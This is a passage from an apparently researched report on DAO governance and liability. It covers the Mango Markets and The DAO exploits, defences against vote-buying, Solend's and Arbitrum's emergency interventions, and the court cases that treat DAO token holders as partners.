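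After taking the money without a vote, Eisenberg used one to try to keep it. Within days, Mango's members approved a deal in which he returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million, and they promised not to seek criminal charges. The promise did not bind the government, which arrested him that December. In January 2023, Mango Labs, a company connected with the DAO, sued him for the rest, arguing that the members had agreed to the deal under duress.

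American authorities brought three cases against him on different legal theories, and none accused him of theft as such. Akin Gump's *A Fractured Framework* explains that the securities regulator treated Mango's token as a security, the commodities regulator relied on a swap (a contract tied to the token's price), and criminal prosecutors used commodities law and the federal wire fraud statute. In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

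Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three of Eisenberg's convictions in May 2025. He threw out the commodities convictions because prosecutors had not tied the trading closely enough to New York, where the trial was held. Judges rarely overrule a jury on that ground, according to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025). That ruling settles only where the government could bring the case. The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that he lied.

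Prosecutors argued that by pressing a button marked "borrow," Eisenberg falsely implied that his collateral was sound and that he would repay. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge replied that Mango had no terms of service and never asked users to promise repayment. The software had measured the collateral itself, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented its value.

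The acquittal does not establish that anything the code permits is lawful, though supporters of "code is law" welcomed it. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge did not accept Mango's software as an answer to the charge that Eisenberg manipulated prices on other exchanges. The judge considered how that trading affected the wider market.

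The wire fraud ruling would matter a good deal to people who buy votes if other courts followed it. An attacker who disguises a proposal as routine maintenance has deceived the voters, but one who describes it accurately and outvotes everyone else may not have lied. The victims could still sue for conversion (taking someone else's property), which does not require deception, but they would have to find the attacker first.

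The prosecutors have appealed. In a brief filed in December 2025, they argued that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They compared Mango's software to the programs banks use to approve loans, and said that people controlled the software and could change or pause it, as they did after Eisenberg took the money. On this view, misleading a program is the same as misleading the business that runs it.

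The appeal was still pending in March 2026, when lawyers in another case relied on the acquittal. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports on two brothers whom prosecutors accuse of taking $25 million from automated trading programs on Ethereum. Their first trial ended without a verdict. One brother's lawyer argued that Ethereum, like Mango, had no terms of service to break. The prosecutor answered that written terms were irrelevant because the brothers had tricked the programs' owners.

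Until an appeal court rules, a DAO could help itself by adopting a written rule that nobody may use a vote to take other people's assets. That would fill one of the gaps Judge Subramanian found at Mango. The DAO of 2016 did the opposite when it declared that its code overrode any plain-language explanation. Someone who emptied it could have cited those terms in their defence.

### What the defences cost

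A DAO can defend itself by making votes more expensive, by giving an attacker less time to remove the money, or by limiting what a vote can change. The last defense is the most thorough. If no vote can alter the contracts that hold deposits, buying votes will not help a thief take them. But then no vote can repair those contracts either, and a single bug could lose all the deposits.

A snapshot raises the cost of votes because the DAO counts only tokens that people held at an earlier time, ideally before anyone knew about the proposal. This defeats flash loans, because a one-transaction loan leaves no earlier balance to count. A snapshot would also have stopped the Neutron attacker, who, according to Whale Alert, staked the tokens 12 minutes before an expedited vote closed. Staking alone did not prevent that attack, because the attacker could abandon $20,200 worth of tokens and still make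 a large profit.

Snapshots also shut out defenders. A holder who hears about a hostile proposal after the snapshot cannot buy more tokens to vote against it, or move the ones she keeps on an exchange, as people found in the Aave brand vote. Someone who held tokens at the snapshot can also sell them and still vote, with nothing left to lose from a bad decision. And a snapshot does little to stop a buyer who is willing to wait. He has to hold the tokens for longer and risk a fall in their price, but that risk is small when the whole purchase costs $951.

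A higher quorum also makes a takeover more expensive, at least where turnout is low. But it can leave an honest DAO unable to decide anything, because lost and abandoned tokens never vote. Abracadabra's organizers gave this reason for cutting its quorum by 90%. Two addresses were then enough to close the DAO down.

Timelocks reduce the share an attacker can remove, since depositors can withdraw during the delay if they notice the proposal and the lending contract has enough cash to pay them. The treasury's money stays in place, so unless somebody can cancel the proposal, the delay only gives Ferry's members two days' notice that they will lose $40 million. Beanstalk's proposal was public for a day before the attacker passed it, and nobody stopped it. A delay also holds up legitimate decisions, including urgent repairs, which is why Neutron and Beanstalk both had a faster route.

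Sometimes an outsider steps in. *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) relays Binance's account of a suspicious proposal against a DAO with a $1.2 million treasury. The exchange says its monitoring found the proposal with less than 48 hours left and its staff helped stop it. The delay worked because a large company happened to be watching. The DAO's members had not elected Binance to protect them, and it had no duty to do so again.

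Another vote is usually too slow, and the attacker may win that one as well. *Legitimate Overrides*, a study of emergency interventions, found that small groups of key holders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident. Security councils and similar elected or appointed bodies took about 90 minutes, and votes on the blockchain took days. The incidents included many besides hostile votes, and DAOs may send different types of incident to different groups. The figures therefore do not prove that key holders would be faster in the same case, although a few signatures are quicker to collect than a vote.

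Many DAOs therefore give a small group a veto. In 2024 ENS set up a council in which any four of eight members could cancel an approved proposal during its timelock. The council could not spend the treasury or pass proposals, and its power was due to lapse after two years. This veto is safer than a general upgrade key because a thief who stole enough members' keys could block proposals but could not drain the treasury.

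Broader powers carry more risk. If a DAO gives a few people enough power to undo any attack, anyone who gets their keys by theft or trickery gains the same power. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) describes how Drift, a trading service, lost about $285 million in April 2026 after attackers gained its administrative rights. That is more than 30 times the loss at Term Finance.

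Even a narrow veto changes who is in charge. Four members of such a council can block an honest proposal they dislike, including one to abolish the council. They can also fail to block an attack because they are asleep, afraid of being sued, or friendly with the person buying the votes. Token holders can limit the veto to attacks by rule, but somebody has to decide what counts as an attack.

A council that was awake would have found the Beanstalk case easy to decide, but Proposal 289 would have been harder. The council would have had two days to judge whether a vote won with 682,191 tokens was an investment or a theft, with $24 million at stake, and a smart contract could not have made that judgment.

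## Who steps in when the code produces a result people reject?

People first had to decide whether to override the code in June 2016, when someone was draining The DAO through a function open to every member. They had no council, no veto and no agreed rule to follow. Arbitrum has a security council for such emergencies, and in 2026 it twice took assets out of wallets whose keys it did not have.

### The DAO, from sale to rescue

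Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote The DAO's code and promoted it. The company hoped The DAO would fund its plan to build door locks that open when someone pays through a blockchain. Between 30 April and 28 May 2016, buyers exchanged about 12 million ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, for about 1.15 billion tokens. The ether they sent was roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence.

Token holders would vote on which projects to fund and would share any profits. The designers foresaw that someone might buy a majority of the tokens and vote to take the money, so they built in two defences. Payments could go only to addresses approved by the curators, a group of well-known Ethereum figures chosen by Slock.it. Holders who disliked a decision could also split off and take their share of the ether into a new "child" DAO.

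The flaw was in the order of the steps for splitting:

1. A member asks the contract to split off her share.
2. The contract works out the share from her token balance and sends that much ether to the child DAO.
3. The contract pays any reward The DAO owes her. If the member is itself a smart contract, receiving this payment triggers its code.
4. The contract sets her token balance to zero.

The attacker used step 3 to request another split. The contract had not yet set the balance to zero, so it sent the same share again. Someone entitled to 250 ether who made the request 30 times would get 7,500.

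Programmers already knew about this type of bug. On 12 June Stephan Tual, a co-founder of Slock.it, assured holders that it put none of The DAO's funds at risk. An attacker began draining the fund on 17 June and took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the total, worth between $50 million and $70 million depending on whether one uses the price before or after the news broke. The child DAO's rules locked the stolen ether for 27 days, which gave everyone else time to debate a response. A group of volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of reach of copycats.

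Under The DAO's terms, its code overrode any plain-language explanation. The day after the attack, someone posted a letter signed "The Attacker" that relied on those terms, though nobody has shown that the thief wrote it. The writer claimed to have used a feature of the contract and threatened to sue anyone who took the ether back. Many people with no sympathy for the thief also opposed a rescue. They argued that Ethereum's promoters had advertised programs that ran without outside interference, and that if developers undid one result, governments and rich investors would ask them to undo others. Supporters of a rescue replied that buyers had agreed to fund projects, not to reward whoever found a bug. They also worried about leaving a thief with more than 4 percent of all ether.

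Developers first planned an update that would only freeze the stolen ether. They dropped it in late June, after researchers found that it would let anyone jam the network at almost no cost. That left a hard fork, a change of rules that takes effect only on computers running the new software. On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether, including the stolen ether, from The DAO and its offshoots into a refund contract. This left the record of the theft on the ledger, but it took the money from the thief and let token holders exchange 100 tokens for one ether.

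It is hard to say who decided on the fork. Developers wrote it, and the team behind Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, used an informal poll to decide whether the software would accept it by default. Holders of 4.54 million ether took part, about 5.5 percent of the 82 million in existence, and 87 percent of that ether favoured the fork. A single address supplied about a quarter of the votes in favour. The turnout would have been too low to approve even a small payment under The DAO's own rules, which required a quorum of 20 percent. DAO tokens carried no votes in the poll, and the result was not binding. Miners, exchanges and everyone else who ran Ethereum software then chose whether to install the update, and most did.

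Some operators kept running the old software. Their ledger, on which the thief kept the ether, became Ethereum Classic, and an exchange began trading its currency within days. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned both currencies and could sell whichever they thought illegitimate, whereas shareholders who lose a vote can't keep a stake in a second version of the company where they won.

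Ethereum's users did not rescue the next large group of victims. In November 2017 someone accidentally disabled a contract on which many multisig wallets depended, trapping about 514,000 ether, then worth around $150 million. In a poll the following April, with votes weighted by ether, 55 percent opposed restoring the money, and the developers never did. Unlike The DAO's loss, this one involved no thief, and it amounted to well under 1 percent of all ether. But The DAO's investors had also benefited from being numerous and from knowing the people who could help them. The owners of the trapped wallets could not demand equal treatment, because nobody had a duty to rescue either group.

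### What the SEC saw behind the votes

In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, published a report on whether The DAO's tokens were securities. Securities are investments that sellers must register unless they qualify for an exemption. Under American law, an arrangement can count as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the managerial efforts of others. The DAO's defenders could argue that token holders relied on their own efforts, since they voted on every project.

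The SEC found that token holders could vote only on proposals the curators had approved. The curators could also decide the order of proposals and, in some circumstances, halve the quorum. Proposals might not contain enough information for an informed choice. The holders were numerous, scattered and mostly pseudonymous, so they could not easily act together to exercise control. The SEC concluded that holders depended on Slock.it, its co-founders and the curators, and that the tokens were securities.

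One piece of evidence that Slock.it's co-founders managed the DAO was that they helped resolve the theft, as investors would expect managers to do. This creates a problem for anyone who helps a DAO in trouble, because the rescue can later serve as evidence that the rescuer was in charge all along.

The SEC chose not to bring charges, so no court tested its reasoning. It applied the existing definition of a security to The DAO's particular facts and did not decide that every DAO token is a security. Its approach was still sensible, because it looked at who people relied on rather than who had a vote. By that standard, The DAO had managers from the day it opened.

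### Solend's two votes

In June 2022 the developers of Solend, a lending service on the Solana blockchain, tried to intervene before any money was lost. One account had borrowed $108 million against a deposit of 5.7 million SOL, Solana's currency, which was about 95 percent of the SOL in Solend's main pool. If the price of SOL fell to $22.30, Solend's program would automatically start selling the collateral, about $21 million of it at first. The developers feared that exchanges on Solana could not absorb such a sale and that other depositors would lose money.

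On 19 June the developers' company, Solend Labs, asked token holders for emergency power to take temporary control of the account and sell the collateral privately. The account's owner had broken no rule. Voting lasted only hours, and the proposal passed with 97.5 percent in favour. One wallet cast more than 1 million of the roughly 1.15 million supporting votes.

Many people were furious that a lending service could vote itself control of a customer's account. The next day Solend Labs put up another proposal to cancel the first and lengthen voting to a full day. It passed with more than 99 percent of the vote. Solend Labs never took over the account. The account's owner moved $25 million of the debt to Mango Markets, and token holders later limited how much any one account could borrow.

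The vote did little to spread responsibility. Solend Labs wrote both proposals and could change the lending program. Critics directed their complaints at the company rather than at the owner of the wallet that had supplied most of the votes, who never had to explain anything. Public anger stopped the plan because the developers had not yet touched the account and still had a business to protect.

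### Arbitrum's twelve key holders

Arbitrum settled in advance who could intervene. Its Security Council has 12 members, any nine of whom can replace the network's core contracts without a vote or a mandatory delay. Under the DAO's original 2023 constitution, token holders elected six members at a time for one-year terms, and no organization was supposed to hold more than three seats. Holders could remove a member early only if at least 10 percent of all eligible tokens and five-sixths of the votes cast supported it.

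The council also has a slower route for routine changes, which originally needed only seven signatures. ChainSecurity audited a proposal to raise that number. The council's elections depend on software. Trail of Bits reviewed changes to that software in *Offchain Labs Security Council Update* (2025) and found that a missing check could let the same nominee into a group of members twice and possibly block the handover to new members.

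The council's members are publicly known. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* identifies one of them as Taylor Monahan, a security specialist. Knowing who they are matters because the council can move other people's assets.

Arbitrum receives messages from Ethereum through a contract called the Inbox. The Inbox normally labels each message with an address derived from its actual sender, so nobody can send an order in someone else's name. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), a post by the council on Arbitrum's forum, describes how the council bypassed this safeguard. Within a single Ethereum transaction, it replaced the Inbox with a version that accepted any sender's name, sent an order in the thief's name to move the money, and restored the original version. Arbitrum carried out the order as though the thief had given it.

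Every account numbers its transactions in sequence. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the council's orders used up the thief's next numbers, which invalidated any transfers the thief had signed in advance with those numbers. The Inbox is back to its ordinary version, but Ethereum's event log still records the swap.

### The April freeze

On 18 April 2026 attackers stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, which issues rsETH, a token that represents ether earning interest elsewhere. They tricked a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, into releasing 116,500 unbacked rsETH. They deposited most of it with Aave as collateral and borrowed real ether. Some of the proceeds reached Arbitrum.

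Two days later, on 20 April, the council moved 30,766 ETH to an address that only the DAO could unlock. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) put its value at about $71.1 million. The council's post gives the time as 11:26 p.m. in New York on 21 April, but that date is wrong, because The Block's article appeared almost 23 hours earlier. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the correct date and also reports that law enforcement had supplied information about the thief's identity.

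Most people who replied on the forum were grateful, though some were also uneasy. Robby Greenfield, who called the freeze the right decision, pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address and that nothing limited this power to recovering stolen funds. Others asked when the council could act, who could request it and whether the authorities had requested this freeze. One wrote, "Governance shouldn't rely on luck." The council explained precisely how it moved the ether but published no criteria for when it would do so again.

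Such powers are useful for fixing software flaws as well as responding to theft. In May the Arbitrum Foundation told the council about a flaw in the timelock contract that carries out the DAO's decisions on Ethereum. According to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the flaw involved a function that could give up the right to submit proposals to that contract. The council reviewed it and installed a repair less than three days after the warning. Nobody lost anything, and few people, if any, would have grounds to object.

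Freezing the Kelp money had needed only nine signatures, but returning it required a vote. On 25 April a group of affected companies asked the DAO to release the ether to a multisig run by Aave Labs, Kelp, EtherFi and the security firm Certora, three of whom would have to sign. Aave Labs, KelpDAO, LayerZero, EtherFi and Compound's *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) estimated that the process would take about 49 days. Several people complained that borrowers with positions at Aave might not be able to wait that long. Delegates also asked whether Arbitrum's users would get their money back before users of other networks.

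A council member joined this discussion as a delegate, saying that the council's part was over. The DAO's rules allow one person to hold both roles, so someone who helped seize the money may later vote on who gets it.

Arbitrum DAO delegates approved the release of $70M in ETH in a preliminary vote in May, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order*. Lawyers for victims of North Korea had already served the DAO with a court notice forbidding any transfer.

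### Who would pay if the council was wrong

The April proposal came with an indemnity, a promise by Aave Labs to cover the legal costs and losses of the Arbitrum Foundation, every council member, and Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum's software. It covered both the release of the ether and the freeze, which the council had already carried out. The indemnity had no upper limit or end date. Aave Labs would pay even if a court found gross negligence or a breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to put someone else's interests first), but not for fraud or wilful misconduct.

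Delegates noticed that the proposed protection left them out. If one of them had to pay damages, the only help would come from an insurance scheme run by the foundation, which Aave Labs would then reimburse. One delegate objected that the scheme might refuse a claim or run out of cover, and that delegates would have to pay for their own defence in the meantime. cryptonewz (2026) reports that the version put to the preliminary vote included delegates, though the protection would take effect only if the DAO adopted it in a binding vote.

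These people evidently did not think that a vote or a line of code would shield them from a lawsuit, since lawyers had drafted uncapped protection for them against claims for breach of duty.

The same question came up again on 29 October, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. Within a day, Arbitrum's council used the Inbox method to move about 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's governance token, out of an address linked to the theft. Nine of the council's 12 members approved the move, according to *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026). At early November prices, the ETH was worth about $19 million and the ARB about $12 million, together about half a percent of what Binance had lost.

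On 5 November, Binance asked Arbitrum DAO to return the frozen assets. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) sets out the terms. Three Binance companies (Nest Exchange, Nest Clearing and Custody, and Nest Trading) would jointly indemnify the foundation, Offchain Labs and the council members without limit. New York law would govern the indemnity, which the parties had to sign before the binding vote began. Binance also agreed to halt the process if a court order restricted the transfer.

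By 2 December the proposal had passed its quorum of 150 million ARB, with 160.6 million in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on 4 December. Even with approval, the assets could not move for at least another 18 days.

Arbitrum began with 10 billion tokens, of which 160.6 million is about 1.6 percent. The frozen ARB alone came to almost half of the quorum. If the thieves had kept it, they could have had a sizeable vote in the DAO whose council was pursuing them. Once the ARB is returned, Binance could have the same influence, though the exchange says it will use the assets to recover what it spent covering customers' losses.

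While token holders voted, lawyers were dealing with the same assets in Abu Dhabi, where courts had granted Binance a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion (DL News, *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*). At a hearing on 1 December, Binance's barrister told the judge that Binance had reached an agreement in principle with the Arbitrum Foundation and would file a formal order for the court's approval. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that Binance must keep any returned assets separate until the court settles who owns them. The foundation could make the agreement because it is a legal entity with lawyers and an address, but moving the assets still required either the DAO's vote or the council's signatures.

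### Does a power to rescue disprove autonomy?

The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* describes two views of the Arbitrum council's April freeze. Supporters think anyone who can recover stolen money should do so, and they stress that the council left ordinary users alone and could not choose where the money went. Opponents think that if the council can freeze a North Korean hacker's funds, someone can later force it to freeze anybody's.

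Supporters have the stronger argument in these two cases. The council recovered about a quarter of the money stolen from Kelp, and its method affected only the targeted addresses, whereas the pause at Neutron stopped everyone. But these results don't show that the power is safe. The claim that the council "could not choose where the money went" describes only how it acted in April and October, because nine members who can order a transfer to a locked address could also order one to themselves.

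Opponents are right that Arbitrum is not autonomous, but its organizers never hid the council, and one forum user called it a feature "WE ALL KNOW ABOUT." Abolishing the council would not remove the power to take users' assets. To return the Binance assets, the DAO has to replace the Inbox and impersonate an address, as the council did, so token holders can also take assets from anyone if enough of them agree. At early November prices, 150 million ARB cost about $23.5 million. A hostile buyer would push up the price, face opposing votes and have to wait weeks, during which users could leave. The council could also block the result, which is a good reason to keep it.

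The DAO of 2016 is a better test of autonomy because nobody held a key that could repair it in time. In that sense, it ran without managers for about three weeks. When it failed, its investors turned to the people who ran the underlying network. An organization without its own emergency power may still be subject to control by the people who run its network, but they have no obligation to help and may refuse, as they did with the wallets in 2017.

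The cases also differ in who could be made to explain the decision afterwards. Ethereum's developers argued for the fork in public under their own names, but each could truthfully say that the users had made the final choice. At Solend, one company could be made to explain. Arbitrum does best, because its council has a list of members, a record of which keys signed and a forum where users can question the members. Token holders can decline to re-elect a member. A court can order named people to act or to stop, and they have the technical power to obey. Opponents of the freeze see this exposure to courts as a weakness, and it is one for people who want money that no government can interfere with. But a court order may be the only way for someone to recover savings that the council has moved by mistake.

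In April, Arbitrum's users had no standard for judging the council's decision. If the council had a published rule, such as acting only on confirmed thefts above a certain size, a victim it ignored could cite that rule, and so could an owner whose assets it wrongly took. Without one, a member can defend almost any decision as an emergency judgment. The two thefts in which the council stepped in this year were both enormous, and in both a large company was ready to indemnify the council's members, which someone who loses $5,000 can't do.

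The indemnities make it more likely that victims will be compensated, but they weaken the council members' personal accountability. Suppose the council froze an innocent person's ether and she won damages from its members. Under the terms Aave Labs offered in April, the company would have to pay the damages, so she would be more likely to collect. The nine people who signed would pay nothing, even if they had been grossly negligent.

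## Who is liable when a DAO has no legal form?

Arbitrum's delegates asked to share in an indemnity because a court might hold them liable for the DAO's decisions. Judges have mostly approached the question of liability through partnership law, and several American rulings have let claimants sue DAOs or their investors on this basis. But none of the rulings described below followed a trial, so none finally decides that token holders are partners.

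### How people become partners by accident

Most of the DAO cases depend on section 16202 of California's Corporations Code. Under it, two or more people form a partnership when they join as co-owners to run a business for profit, even if they don't mean to form one. They only have to intend to run the business together. Other states have similar rules. These rules don't cover groups that register as a company or another legal entity.

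Ferry DAO carries on a business for profit because it keeps the fees it charges borrowers. This would be true even in a year when it lost money. A DAO that only gives grants to medical researchers might fail this part of the test.

It is less obvious that Ferry's token holders have associated with one another. Most are strangers who bought the same token, much like shareholders in a large company. But when a company uses shareholders' money for a security check, the company itself hires the security firm. Ferry has no company, so it is natural to say that the voters hired the firm together. A holder who has never voted can more plausibly deny having associated with the others.

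Defendants usually fight hardest over co-ownership. Judges look at whether people have a right to take part in management, share profits and losses, and have contributed money, property or work. Ferry's holders control the treasury and could vote to divide it among themselves. They have never done so, but California courts treat profit sharing as evidence of a partnership and don't require it. Ferry's depositors earn interest but have no vote, so they are more like lenders than owners.

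Ferry would therefore struggle to persuade a California judge that it was not a partnership. It is harder to say who the partners are, and claimants have given different answers.

### The bZx theft

A court applied the test to a DAO, probably for the first time, after a theft. bZx offered loans and margin trading, in which customers bet with borrowed money. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran it through a company, bZeroX LLC, until August 2021. The company then dissolved after handing control to bZx DAO, whose members held the BZRX token. Kistner had said on a public call that when regulators asked the project to comply, the founders would be unable to do anything "because we've given it all to the community."

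On 5 November 2021, someone emailed a bZx developer a Word document containing malware. The thief used it to obtain a private key that controlled customers' funds on two of the three blockchains bZx used. Losses on those two came to about $55 million. Customers lost nothing on the third, Ethereum, where bZx had finished installing its protections. The DAO approved a plan to give victims "debt tokens" that it would gradually buy back. The victims said full repayment would take thousands of years.

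In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), nineteen customers who had lost $1.7 million between them sued for negligence in the Southern District of California. The defendants moved to dismiss the case, so Judge Larry Burns had to decide whether the claim could succeed if everything in the complaint were true. He held that bZx plausibly owed the customers a duty of care. It had promised that their money was safe, and hackers had already robbed it three times in 2020.

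Nobody seriously disputed that bZx DAO was an association or that it sought a profit, so the argument was about whether token holders were co-owners. The founders' side said that token holders could vote only on a narrow set of matters. Burns replied that partners may each control only part of a business. He relied on allegations that the holders could hire people, spend the treasury and distribute it to themselves like dividends. The founders' side also warned that exposing every token holder to unlimited liability would radically expand partnership law. Burns was not persuaded, because the people behind bZx could have registered the DAO as a limited liability company and had chosen not to.

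On the customers' theory, anyone who held a BZRX token was a partner. Burns went through the defendants to see whether he could infer that each had held some:

- Kistner and Bean had allegedly taken part in decisions that only token holders could make, so both were plausibly partners. Kistner stayed in the case. Bean got out because he had too little connection with California for the court to have power over him.
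- Hashed International and AGE Crypto, two investors, stayed in although both denied ever holding the tokens. They had offered no evidence, and Burns left the matter for later.
- Leveragebox LLC operated the trading platform at the time of the theft. It got out because the customers had not alleged that it held tokens, helped to manage the DAO or shared its profits.

Leveragebox, the company that ran the platform, was no longer a defendant, while two investors that said they had never owned a token remained in the lawsuit. The customers could have amended their complaint to bring Leveragebox back. Still, the result shows that token ownership can be a poor guide to who is responsible for a theft.

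Any victim who had held BZRX tokens at the time would have been a partner in the organization they were suing, and jointly liable for its negligence. The victims' complaint stated that none of them had held "meaningful stakes," and Burns accepted that this might mean they had held nothing.

The law firm Dechert, in *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*, warned against drawing hasty conclusions from a ruling made so early in the case. Judge Burns decided only that the negligence claim could proceed against some of the defendants. Another federal judge, citing the case 20 months later, described its partnership claims as allegations that the court had accepted.

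### What a small holder could owe

Suppose Maya held 0.01 percent of the BZRX tokens on the day of the theft, and a court ultimately ruled that every holder was a partner. Her proportional share of the $55 million loss would be $5,500. But because partners are jointly and severally liable, the victims could pursue her for the whole $55 million.

Some rules would limit partners' personal liability. In California, claimants normally cannot take a partner's property until they have won a judgment against her personally and tried to collect from the partnership's own assets. If they collected $5 million from the DAO's treasury, they could seek the remaining $50 million from Maya and any other partners they had sued. A partner is also not personally liable for debts that arose before she joined, so someone who bought tokens the day after the theft would not have to pay this claim.

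A partner who pays more than her share can demand contribution from the others. Suppose the victims take Maya's savings of $200,000, which is $194,500 more than her share. She can seek the difference from the holders of the other 99.99 percent, but she has to find them first. Most are known only by their wallet addresses, and the victims, who had far more money at stake, presumably looked for them before coming to her.

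Even the $5,500 figure depends on a court inferring that the holders agreed to divide losses in proportion to their tokens. By default, California partners share profits and losses equally, so a holder of 0.01 percent of the tokens would owe as much as a holder of 10 percent.

In practice, claimants have little reason to spend years suing someone like Maya. The cases below all concern a DAO's treasury, its founders or large investment firms. But she cannot rule out the risk or judge its size from the price of a token.

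### Serving papers on a chat box

Before a court can make a defendant pay, the claimant has to serve the defendant, which means formally delivering the court papers. Ooki DAO, formerly bZx DAO, had no office or registered agent to accept them.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures trading, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 for running an illegal trading platform. It delivered the papers through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted a notice in Ooki's online forum. On 3 October, the Northern District of California (2022) approved this method and treated the DAO as served from the day the CFTC used it.

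Four organizations that were not parties to the case objected in amicus briefs, which let outsiders offer a court their views. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023) identifies them as LeXpunK, the DeFi Education Fund and two investment firms, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. According to Willkie's *CFTC Brings First of Its Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2023), their main objection was that a chat message and a forum post did not give token holders due process.

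Judge William Orrick partly agreed. In December he found that the DAO knew about the lawsuit, but he told the CFTC to also serve at least one token holder. *CFTC Must Serve Ooki DAO Founders After Chat Box Uproar* (Jarvis, 2022) reported that the papers had to go to the founders. Serving them was easy for the CFTC, which had settled with Bean and Kistner on the day it served the DAO. A regulator facing a DAO with anonymous founders would have had no obvious person to serve. A week after his order, Orrick confirmed that the forum and chat box had been a proper way to serve the DAO, according to Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC’s Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022).

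Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO against the CFTC. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale, gave a likely reason in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. Anyone who appeared for Ooki would have identified themselves as a member, and members might be personally liable. A company director can instruct lawyers without becoming liable for the company's debts, but an Ooki member could not count on that protection. Large firms used amicus briefs to argue some of the points a defendant could have raised, without joining the DAO.

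In June 2023 Judge Orrick of the Northern District of California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, which a court can do when a defendant fails to respond. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. Orrick also barred the DAO from further violations and ordered its website removed, which he thought might be the only way to give the ban any effect. The CFTC called the result a "sweeping victory" in its introduction to the *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023), and noted that the order extended to companies providing web hosting or domain registration.

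The CFTC won less on the law. In a default, the judge takes the claimant's factual allegations as true because nobody has contested them. Orrick declined to adopt the "findings of fact" that the CFTC had drafted for him to sign. He treated Ooki as an unincorporated association, a broad category for people who join together without registering, which was enough to make the DAO a defendant. He did not decide that Ooki was a general partnership or order any individual token holder to pay.

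### The claim that Lido is only software

Lido is a far larger business. It pools customers' ether and stakes it, meaning it puts the ether up as collateral for the computers that validate Ethereum's transactions. Lido keeps 5 percent of the rewards these validators earn. It was allegedly staking more than $30 billion and making about $50 million a year.

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO, Lido's governance token, on an exchange in April and May 2023. He sold them at a loss in June and sued in December, claiming that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities. He named the DAO and four investment firms as defendants: Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures. He did not sue Lido's three founders. One lives in Cyprus and another in the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, an Australian territory. The third founder's location seems to be unknown.

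Lido DAO did not respond. After the judge let Samuels serve it by alternative means, a company called Dolphin CL, LLC appeared in court "with respect to" Lido and argued that there was nobody to sue. Dolphin described Lido as a set of programs at public addresses on Ethereum that no person or group owned or operated, and said anyone could copy the code under a free licence and launch another Lido. It called the token holders' votes merely "polls" and argued that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity.

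Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* in November 2024. According to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people, and Chhabria considered these "the actions of an entity run by people." He found Dolphin's point about employees circular because it assumed that Lido wasn't an entity in order to prove that it wasn't. The free licence didn't help the argument either, because Samuels was suing whoever operated one particular copy of the software, the one with the treasury and the staff.

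Dolphin's argument would be stronger for someone who published a program and had no further role in it, since that person has a good case for not being in business with the strangers who use it. But Lido's token holders chose the validators for customers' ether, and the DAO kept a share of the rewards. Chhabria also wondered how Dolphin could speak for Lido while seeming to disclaim any connection with it. He considered the argument only because Samuels did not object.

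The investment firms argued that Lido did not work like a partnership, not that it was just software. A new partner normally needs the consent of all the existing ones, and a partnership normally has to buy out a partner who leaves, whereas anyone can buy or sell Lido's LDO tokens. Chhabria answered that partners can change these default rules by agreement, even an unspoken one. Lido's founders had designed it so that people could join and leave by trading tokens, so it was reasonable to infer such an agreement.

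The bZx customers had said that every holder was a partner, but Samuels limited the partnership to those able to take a meaningful part in running the business. Chhabria compared that standard with what Samuels alleged about each firm.

| Investor | Alleged purchase | Alleged part in running Lido | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 100 million LDO, a tenth of the supply | Guided Lido's development and advised on governance | Stayed in |
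| Andreessen Horowitz | $70 million of LDO | Announced that it would take part in governance and gave a view on Lido's priorities | Stayed in |
| Dragonfly | $25 million of LDO, then more | Voted for Lido to sell it more tokens and said it looked forward to being more active | Stayed in, as "a closer call" |
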